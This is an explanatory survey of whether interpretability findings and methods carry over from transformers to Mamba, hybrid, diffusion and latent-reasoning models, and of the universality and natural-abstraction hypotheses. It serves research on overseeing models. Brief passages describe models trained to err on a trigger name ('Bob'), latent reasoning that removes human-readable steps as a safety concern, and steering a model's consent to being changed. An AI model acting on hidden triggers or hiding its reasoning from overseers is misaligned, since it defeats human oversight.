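# Whether Interpretability Insights Transfer Across Changes in AI Architecture

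## How language models are built and how researchers study their insides

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Developers choose how a network learns, but training leaves it with millions or billions of numbers whose meaning nobody wrote down, and interpretability researchers try to work that meaning out afterwards. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a test of a model's answers can miss a problem that an examination of its insides might catch. Most of the work on language models has dealt with a single architecture, the transformer, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. (An architecture is the fixed design of a network, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect, as distinct from the numbers it learns.)

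*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that small transformers copy repeated text using two components called attention heads, which sit in different layers and work together. Two years later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented a language model that has no attention but also copies repeated text very well. Gu and Dao used that task to guide the model's design. If the next generation of AI models resembled Mamba, they would have no attention heads for researchers to find. But they might copy text by the same steps with different parts, and the methods that uncovered the heads might uncover those parts too.

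### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a very large one). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and a layer never overwrites it. The layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part, also known as an MLP. With $h$ for the residual stream, one layer does this:

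$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

In a transformer, the vector at the end equals the original token vector plus everything each component added along the way, so researchers can examine what a given component contributed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this additive flow as one reason transformers lend themselves to this kind of analysis.

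Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several parallel heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the current and earlier positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It then adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what information it moves. The model keeps the keys and values of every earlier token instead of compressing them into a summary, but the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length.

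The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back down to the original size. Elhage and colleagues estimate that these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The layers seem to play a large part in recalling facts, and they have been harder to understand than attention. The 2021 analysis of copying left them out and used toy transformers made only of attention.

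### Designs that depart from the transformer

Mamba is a recurrent model: it carries the past in a state of fixed size and updates that state token by token. In outline,

$$s_t = A\,s_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,s_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at the current token, $s_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. In earlier models of this family $A$, $B$ and $C$ stayed the same at every step, so the model had no way to store an important word and skip a filler word. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current token, which allows exactly that. The state never grows, so each new token costs the same however long the text has become, and their model generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. The weak point is that a fixed state can only hold so much. Mamba also has no separate feed-forward layers, and inside each block a small convolution mixes every token with the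 few just before it. One thing does stay the same: as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, lay out in their equations, each Mamba layer still adds its output to a residual stream.

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, such as Mamba layers, with attention layers. A Mamba layer needs less computation than an attention layer but can lose information from far back in the text, as *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) explains. Designers therefore use many Mamba layers and add a few attention layers to retrieve that information. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied two hybrid families that companies have already released: Qwen3.5, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Granite 4.0, with four attention layers out of 40. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence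 Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at eight billion parameters in which a hybrid outperformed models built from either kind of layer alone. Studying only a hybrid's attention layers would be misleading, because when Zeng and colleagues removed the first recurrent layer, accuracy at looking up an item in the prompt fell to 5% or less, even with every attention layer still in place.

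A diffusion language model can generate tokens in an order other than left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called LLaDA. In training, the researchers hid a random share of the tokens in each text, anywhere from almost none to all, and had the network predict all the hidden ones at once. To write an answer, LLaDA starts from a row of blanks, fills in every blank, blanks out some of its guesses again (usually those it gave the lowest probability) and repeats. The network is still a transformer, with the same attention and feed-forward parts, but it lacks the rule that a position may only read from earlier positions, so information flows in both directions. At eight billion parameters, LLaDA scored 65.9 on MMLU, a broad exam, where Meta's Llama 3 of the same size scored 65.4. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and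 Llama 3 scored 57.6. These results are respectable for a first attempt at that size, since Llama 3 was trained on more than six times as much text.

Ordinary language models reason by writing out their steps in words, a practice known as chain of thought. Latent reasoning models use vectors in place of these written steps. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It feeds the last layer's output vector directly back into the model as the next input. They trained GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, on worked solutions and replaced the written steps with such vectors one stage at a time. On a logic puzzle that rewards planning ahead, this did better than written reasoning, and a single vector seemed able to hold several possible next steps at once. The method leaves GPT-2's components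 unchanged but removes the text a human could have read. The vectors have no inherent meaning in words, which *Ulterior Motives* (2026) identifies as the source of the safety concern.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it runs. Researchers first want to use them to list the network's features, which are the properties of the input that it represents internally. This is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The same network has a dedicated car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition. Since cars and dogs seldom appear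 together, the network can store both in the same neurons and still tell them apart, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons.

This is why researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular mix of many neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation and give counterexamples. They also point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

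The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Mallen and Belrose trained transformers to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes using only prompts without Bob. On the Bob prompts, the probes could still pick out the correct answer from the activations, even though the model's output was wrong. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) later repeated the experiment on other models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. A probe alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

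Steering tests for an effect by intervening. Take a multiple-choice question that asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, where answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses. Researchers run many such questions with the accepting answer filled in, then again with the refusing answer, and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$v = \text{average}(h \mid \text{accepts}) - \text{average}(h \mid \text{refuses})$$

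Adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream during a later conversation should push the model towards accepting changes, and subtracting it should push the model away from accepting them. The strength of this effect varies a lot with the behaviour and the layer, and in some cases the effect doesn't occur.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens as a way to see a transformer's prediction as it forms. The residual stream has the same shape at every layer, so researchers can apply the final unembedding to it partway through the model and see which tokens score highest. Before any layer has run, the lens can only reflect which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path from embedding to unembedding often stores word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At later layers, the predictions draw on progressively more of the context.

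Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 a short made-up dictionary in which each word stood for another (mango for wood, cherry for steel), followed by a question about one entry. Each pair of prompts shared a dictionary but asked about different words, such as "banana" and "ginger". They saved the output of one block of recurrent layers at the final position of the banana run and pasted it into the ginger run. The model then gave banana's value in 99 of 100 pairs. Pasting from any other recurrent block had no effect. Deleting the crucial block left accuracy at 100% because later layers made up for the loss, so deletion alone could have suggested that the block was unimportant.

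The last tool, the sparse autoencoder or SAE, tries to undo superposition without anyone saying in advance which features to look for. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation $x$, it computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and rebuilds $x$ by adding up the feature directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

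$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on activations of only 768 numbers. In such an SAE, the activation at the French word "chien" might break down into large amounts of "French text" and "dog", with the other 24,574 features at or near zero. Real features are often simpler, and many fire on a single kind of token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may be illusory or play no part in what the model does.

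SAEs have a big advantage for comparing architectures because they need only a vector of activations, which both transformers and Mamba have. Wang and colleagues point out that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons, so matching the two models neuron by neuron makes little sense.

### The induction circuit

The copying mechanism from the start of this section is the best-known circuit in language models, and researchers often return to it when they compare architectures. For example, a model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has to predict the next token.

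First, an attention head in an early layer always reads from the position just before the current one. At "sat", that head copies in some information about "cat". The residual stream at "sat" then contains information about both the current token and the one before it.

In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, computes its keys from those copied traces, so each key encodes the previous token. The key at "sat" therefore encodes "cat". At the end of the text the current token is "cat", so the query also encodes "cat" and best matches the key at the first "sat". The head reads the value there and adds it to the residual stream at the final position, which raises the score of "sat". In general, if token A came directly before token B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit makes B more likely.

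Induction heads rely on shifted keys, which depend on the output of an earlier head. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two layers but not in those with one. A one-layer model can only learn looser associations, which have odd side effects. For example, a single head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … at mind" more likely.

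To check their account, they fed the two-layer model sequences of random tokens, repeated several times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though nothing the model had learned about English could help it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, raises the probability of the token that followed the current one last time. Researchers can run the same test on Mamba, which has no attention, to see whether it predicts the repeats, but they can't explain the result in terms of keys and queries because Mamba has neither.

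Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict a text better the further into it they get. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where switching off induction heads damages in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is correlational, as the team stresses. So even within transformers, people extend some claims about induction heads from small models to large ones on weaker evidence than the original discovery had.

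### Where the question came from

The hope that such discoveries would carry over predates the work on language models. While writing about image networks in 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims they called speculative. Two were that features and circuits exist and that people can study them rigorously. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

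The researchers' evidence was thin, and they called it "anecdotal." They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks of different design. They had also found such low-level features in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. These findings are encouraging but limited, because the features are simple ones from the early layers and all four networks belong to one broad family, the convolutional networks. Later researchers have developed much further the separate argument for why different networks might converge at all.

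Olah and colleagues saw that the way researchers should study models depended heavily on how far universality held. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, where some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others from scratch.

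The first real test came almost immediately, when interpretability researchers turned from image networks to transformers, and the result looks a lot like the middle case. Elhage and colleagues reported that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking because attention heads resemble nothing in a convolutional network. But superposition also appeared in language models, whose neurons respond to several unrelated things, much as the cat-and-car neuron did.

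By 2024 the transformer also looked replaceable. Paulo and colleagues observed that two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, now matched transformers of equal size. They reasoned that future systems might use completely new architectures, so they tested which transformer tools would still work. Later that year, Wang and colleagues asked whether findings in one model would transfer to others, because this could show how much of researchers' current understanding would remain useful. Hybrid models have since gone into general release, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

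## What it means for an insight to transfer

Interpretability research produces three kinds of knowledge. A finding is a statement about one or more models, such as "this head attends to the previous token". A method is a procedure for learning about a model, such as activation patching. Know-how is what researchers learn about which questions to ask, which controls to run and which mistakes to expect.

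A finding about one kind of model transfers if it is also true of another kind. A method transfers if it gives valid results when researchers rerun it on the other kind. Having to train a new SAE or probe for Mamba doesn't count as a failure, because researchers normally train a new one for each transformer too. Know-how transfers if it makes work on the new models faster or less prone to error. Know-how transfer is the hardest of the three to measure, but the forum post *Why I’m not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* relies on it, arguing that a second language model will be much easier to understand than the first.

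### Findings and methods can come apart

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated several transformer experiments on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. In one, they saved the model's activations on "Michael Jordan professionally played", then changed the name to Pelé, which changed the answer from basketball to soccer. They could restore "basketball" by pasting the saved activations back into the early and middle layers at the end of the name, or into the late layers at the end of the prompt. Researchers had found the same two places in GPT models. In transformers, the feed-forward layers matter at the first place but not at the second. No part of Mamba showed that pattern, so this finding about components did not transfer, although the method did.

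The reverse appears to have happened with attention knockout, where the finding transferred but the method did not. In a transformer, researchers can cut the link between two chosen tokens and see whether the model still recalls a fact. Mamba mixes tokens through a convolution and a nonlinear function, which makes a single link very hard to cut, so Sen Sharma and colleagues cut one token off from all later ones instead. Information about the subject and the relation still seemed to move through Mamba much as it does through GPT models, though this blunter method couldn't isolate the role of the prompt's last token.

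### What counts as the same

To find transfer, we need a criterion for when two models do the same thing. "Head 1 of layer 3 attends to the previous token" may well be false of the same transformer trained again from a different random start, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) suggests five things that two components might share: their function, their position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of transformers, with nine training runs of each size. The heads consistently emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position varied a good deal more, so a claim about when these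 heads form transfers better than a claim about their position.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. They count two explanations as equivalent only if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a variant's activations are more like its parent's than the other model's. A score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison, and 0 means they are always distinguishable.

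They tried this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two, even though both families are transformers. So if a finding about GPT-2 fails in Mamba, the change in architecture may not be the cause, because the finding might have failed in another transformer too.

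### Which changes disturb the most

The possible changes to AI systems run roughly from the least to the most disruptive:

| Change | Example | What researchers can no longer count on |
|---|---|---|
| A swapped component | Attention heads that share keys and values | Results about individual heads |
| A new way of mixing information across positions | Mamba | Attention patterns to read and links to cut |
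| A new order of generating text | LLaDA | A single next token that reveals the model's choice |
| Reasoning outside words | Coconut | Written steps to compare with the activations |
| A new training paradigm | Learning that continues after release | Features and circuits that stay as researchers found them |
| No gradient descent | A program found by evolutionary search | Possibly, any activations at all |

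This order is only a rule of thumb. Coconut keeps all of GPT-2's components, so a tool that depends on attention heads would work better in Coconut than in Mamba, which is higher in the table. New training methods can also leave the architecture unchanged, but they are low in the table because they can change what a network learns to do as well as which parts do it.

Changing even one component of a transformer can make an interpretability method less effective or its results harder to interpret. Many recent transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that intervening on the most influential single head flipped the outcome in 43% to 63% of cases in models with ordinary attention, but in only 20% with grouped-query attention. Most published work on heads comes from models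 with ordinary attention. Mixture-of-experts models, another common variant, replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each input. As Barez and colleagues point out, patching an activation in such a model can change which experts the router picks later on. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the patched information or the rerouting changed the answer.

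### The assumption test

A more reliable approach is to list the assumptions an insight depends on and check which of them the new system still meets. The well-known technique ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a good example because it relies on both general and specific assumptions.

ROME changes a single fact in a language model, for instance by moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts before editing anything. They added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They then restored clean activations one at a time. Restoring the one at the end of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, and most of that effect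 seemed to come from the feed-forward layers.

The edit itself treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory. The matrix takes in a key vector that stands for the subject and returns a value vector that carries facts about it. To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying this out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that $W$ usually receives, and including it means the edit disturbs other facts only slightly. The added term is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

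Causal tracing requires only a prompt with a known answer and the ability to save and overwrite activations. A rank-one edit requires a matrix whose input identifies the subject and whose output influences the answer. ROME, as published, also assumes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store the fact being edited. Mamba meets the requirements for causal tracing and rank-one edits but has no separate feed-forward layers.

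The forum user scasper, who wrote the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, made the same distinction when a reader asked whether interpretability research would become obsolete if transformers were not the final form of AI. Scasper replied that ROME is specific to transformers, while causal tracing and rank-one editing are more general principles. The technique's history supports this, since Meng and colleagues adapted their edit from earlier work on a convolutional network.

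The Mamba experiments support it too. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried rank-one edits on three matrices in every Mamba layer, using 2,000 false facts. Edits to all three worked well across a range of early and middle layers. Their patching results had pointed towards the matrix that feeds Mamba's gate, but edits there suddenly got worse at some middle layers, and the output matrix worked best overall.

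Know-how from earlier work on transformers helped here. That work had shown that the places patching highlights aren't necessarily the best places to edit, which was one reason the researchers tried every location. It had also shown that adding noise, as Meng and colleagues did, can push a model into states it would never normally reach, so the researchers swapped one name for another instead.

### A finding about one attention head

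The same test works for a much narrower claim. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that head 24 in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B picks out the right letter in multiple-choice questions. It depends on a head in layer 16, which gathers information about each answer option at the line break that follows it. Head 24 then attends mostly to the line break after the correct option. In a pruned version of the model, switching off either head cut accuracy on MMLU from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing. In the full model, other components can partly make up for the loss. When it had to look up one of 20 dictionary entries, removing head 24 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 62%.

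The parts of the claim depend on different assumptions. The head's number is specific to this set of weights, so retraining Llama would probably change it. The sharp focus on a single line break depends on attention. The underlying strategy, gathering each option and then selecting among them, requires only that the model can move information between positions in two steps and that the task needs a lookup.

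The number of heads, and perhaps their sharp focus, should therefore not transfer to Mamba, but the strategy could. Bick and colleagues found this pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention. Its heads (the paper's term for any component that mixes positions) spread their focus more widely, so it needed more of them. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one selecting head, while the pruned Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. They also found the strategy in a second Mamba model, but that model had learned by imitating Llama, so it is weaker evidence.

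### Hard cases

Hybrids meet some assumptions in some layers and not in others. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from reading earlier text at the final position, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests that need knowledge but little lookup stayed at about 70%. The finding that a few attention heads do the final selecting therefore holds in this hybrid. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this finding, switching off heads one at a time to find the important ones and using the results to design a new hybrid. But lookup can also depend on recurrent layers, since it suffered badly when Zeng and colleagues removed a hybrid's first recurrent layer. Researchers therefore have to apply the test to each type of layer in a hybrid.

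Two models can also run the same algorithm with different parts. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a recall task where the right answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. The attention model learned the induction circuit, in which one layer attaches each key to its value and a later layer looks up the value. Mamba did both steps in a single layer. Its short convolution attached the key to the value, usually at the position of the next key instead of at the value, and its recurrent part did the lookup. Arora and colleagues still call this induction because it has the same two steps.

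If that is right, the finding that "the model recalls by induction" transfers, but the finding that "an induction head reads from an earlier head" does not. Knowing the algorithm may be enough to predict how a model will behave, but switching the behaviour off requires knowing where in the model it is carried out.

In the same experiments, one method ran without error but misled the researchers. Arora and colleagues at first patched activations only between layers. In the attention model, patching the value restored the answer, which is a sign of induction. In most of the Mamba models, only patching the final query restored it, so Mamba seemed to fetch the answer directly, without induction. The results looked convincing, with the largest Mamba model recovering its full original probability of 90.3%. But the test worked only if the two steps of induction happened in different layers, and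 the researchers found the first step only when they patched inside the layer.

Other tools can return meaningless output. The logit lens converts any vector of the right length into a ranking of tokens, even if that vector is not a prediction in progress. It relies on residual connections, as does the tuned lens, a trained refinement of it. A method has transferred only once researchers have an independent reason to trust its output on the new system.

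One way to get such a reason is to test the method on models whose workings are already known. Sun and Toneva did this for their own score. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others look for duplicates. Across 600 variants, the score cleanly separated the sorting models from the counting ones. All the variants were transformers, so using the score on Mamba would require repeating the test with recurrent models.

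### Transfer beyond transformers so far

Barez and colleagues conclude that "at least a few" techniques carry over beyond transformers, "with varying success". They cite adaptations of steering, the tuned lens, knowledge editing and circuit evaluation to recurrent models or to models that process images as well as text. This is mostly evidence that methods transfer. About findings, they say only that some initial results suggest several may be general properties of neural networks.

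They also describe gaps that adapting old tools may not fill. Many studies infer what a model is doing from its next token, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request, but a diffusion model that fills in many positions at once lacks such a convenient sign. Earlier work on transformers also doesn't settle how a recurrent model's state stores information, whether superposition occurs there, or how to trace a cause through repeated updates.

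## Why different networks might learn the same representations

There is a general argument for expecting findings to transfer, even to architectures that nobody has built yet. It starts from the data, not the network, and goes roughly like this:

1. The data that networks learn from have structure, because the world behind them has structure.
2. A network can't predict the data well without capturing that structure.
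3. Only a few representations capture it well.
4. Training finds one of those few, whatever the architecture.

If all four premises hold, much of what researchers learn about how transformers represent the world should also be true of whatever replaces them.

The data very plausibly have structure. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of balls bouncing around in a box. Chaos soon erases nearly all information about where each ball started, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Predicting how the balls will behave later requires those few quantities, and hardly anything else helps. Good prediction also seems to require capturing such structure, at least when there is far too much data to memorize.

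It is less clear that only a few representations would work. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. Quine popularized, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that fewer representations work as networks take on more tasks, because each task rules some out. Predicting internet text amounts to a very large number of tasks, but many representations could still remain.

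A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on Wentworth's post. The reader accepted that simple summaries of the world are useful but doubted that they are unique, since rival schools of scientists often describe the same phenomenon with different concepts. Another reader suspected that human concepts such as justice depend partly on people's instincts and history. Wentworth replied to the second reader that natural concepts are approximately discrete, which also bears on the first objection. In his view, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but no two people have slightly different concepts of it. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. If Wentworth is right, a new architecture might lack some of the transformer's concepts, but researchers could recognize the ones it has.

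Huh and colleagues give two reasons for the last premise, that training finds these representations whatever the architecture. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best one, even if their designs differ. Networks also tend towards simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size. But which fits are simple may depend on the architecture. An attention head can copy a word from far back in a text about as easily as from nearby, while a recurrent model has to keep the word in its state throughout the text in between. The same bias towards simplicity could therefore lead two architectures to different solutions on the same data.

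### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces." The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them recover more and more of the underlying world.

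Two networks' vectors are hard to compare directly because they may differ in length and their individual numbers don't correspond. Huh and colleagues instead run the same inputs through both networks and, within each network, compute the inner product of every pair of vectors. The resulting table, called a kernel, shows how similar the network's vectors are for each pair of inputs. They then compare the two kernels, mostly by looking at nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the $k$ closest other inputs in each network and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same inputs.

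Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures and training methods, and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often captions with similar representations in that model belonged to images with similar representations in a vision model. But the score for this overlap only reached 0.16, and they left open whether that indicates strong alignment or major differences.

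They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one image and exactly one caption. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

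This is large when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance would predict. Since images and captions match one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on captions end up with the same kernel. Something like this seems to happen with colours. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both of the resulting colour layouts roughly matched human perception.

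The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, but it assumes that the network can represent this kernel and that training reaches the optimum. It covers only one family of training methods. Real images and captions also don't match one to one, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Huh and colleagues add that highly specialized systems might not converge, and that some of the convergence may come from researchers building similar, human-like systems.

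If the hypothesis held in full, probes and steering vectors would be easy to transfer between models. Two sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, which researchers could work out from some shared inputs and apply to the probe or steering vector. The hypothesis would help less with transferring circuits, because two networks could produce the same inner products through different computations.

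### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to predicting things far away. For example, a gear's angle is all one needs to know about the gear to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of "cognitive architectures" learn approximately the same summaries. Convergence matters most for transfer, and Wentworth hoped to establish it mainly by proving theorems.

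Wentworth and Lorell have since proved one. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is recoverable from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. The answer is that $\Lambda$ must meet two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

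The condition on the left, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The one on the right, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Temperature satisfies both conditions when the observations are two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Alice can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by looking at those in the other.

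The proof is that Bob's variable also has to account for everything the chunks have in common, including the temperature, so it must contain the temperature. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable couldn't be worked out from $X_1$ alone. Bob could then use $X_1$ as his variable, and Alice's couldn't be worked out from it. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin will usually have the same median, so anyone who knows the bias can predict that median.

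This does answer Quine's problem, but only partly. Variables like this don't always exist, and real networks don't make exactly the same predictions. "Recoverable" also allows any function, however complicated, so a new architecture could contain the concept in a form that no simple probe would find.

In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, Wentworth (2022) explains how selection theorems could help researchers move to a new architecture. He complains that in today's interpretability work, "most of the knowledge gained is reset when the next hot thing comes out." With the right theorems, researchers who found a circuit in one network could work backwards to the feature of the environment that produced it, then forwards to the matching structure in a different network, so they would know what to look for and where. Wentworth says the main thing missing is the theorems.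 Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formally proved several of the programme's earlier results but criticized its progress and research methods.

### How much of the measured similarity is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores go up simply because networks get bigger.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. Suppose two networks' vectors have nothing to do with each other. The covariance between an entry in one network and an entry in the other should then be about zero, but in a finite sample it never is exactly. Let $C$ be the table of all these covariances. If the entries are independent with variance 1, Gröger and colleagues show that

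$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths and $n$ is the number of inputs. Each accidental covariance is small, but wide networks have a great many of them. This affects CKA (centered kernel alignment), a popular score that compares two whole kernels. For unrelated networks, CKA grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs, and in the language-vision comparison that ratio went as high as 8.

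Depth has a similar effect. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs, so chance alone tends to produce a higher best score.

Their correction works by destroying the true pairing and seeing what score remains:

1. Compute the score with each image matched to its own caption.
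2. Shuffle the captions so that the pairs are random, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Pool all the scores and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceed.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. To correct for depth, the researchers apply each shuffle to every layer and record the best pair again, so the threshold comes from the same search as the original score.

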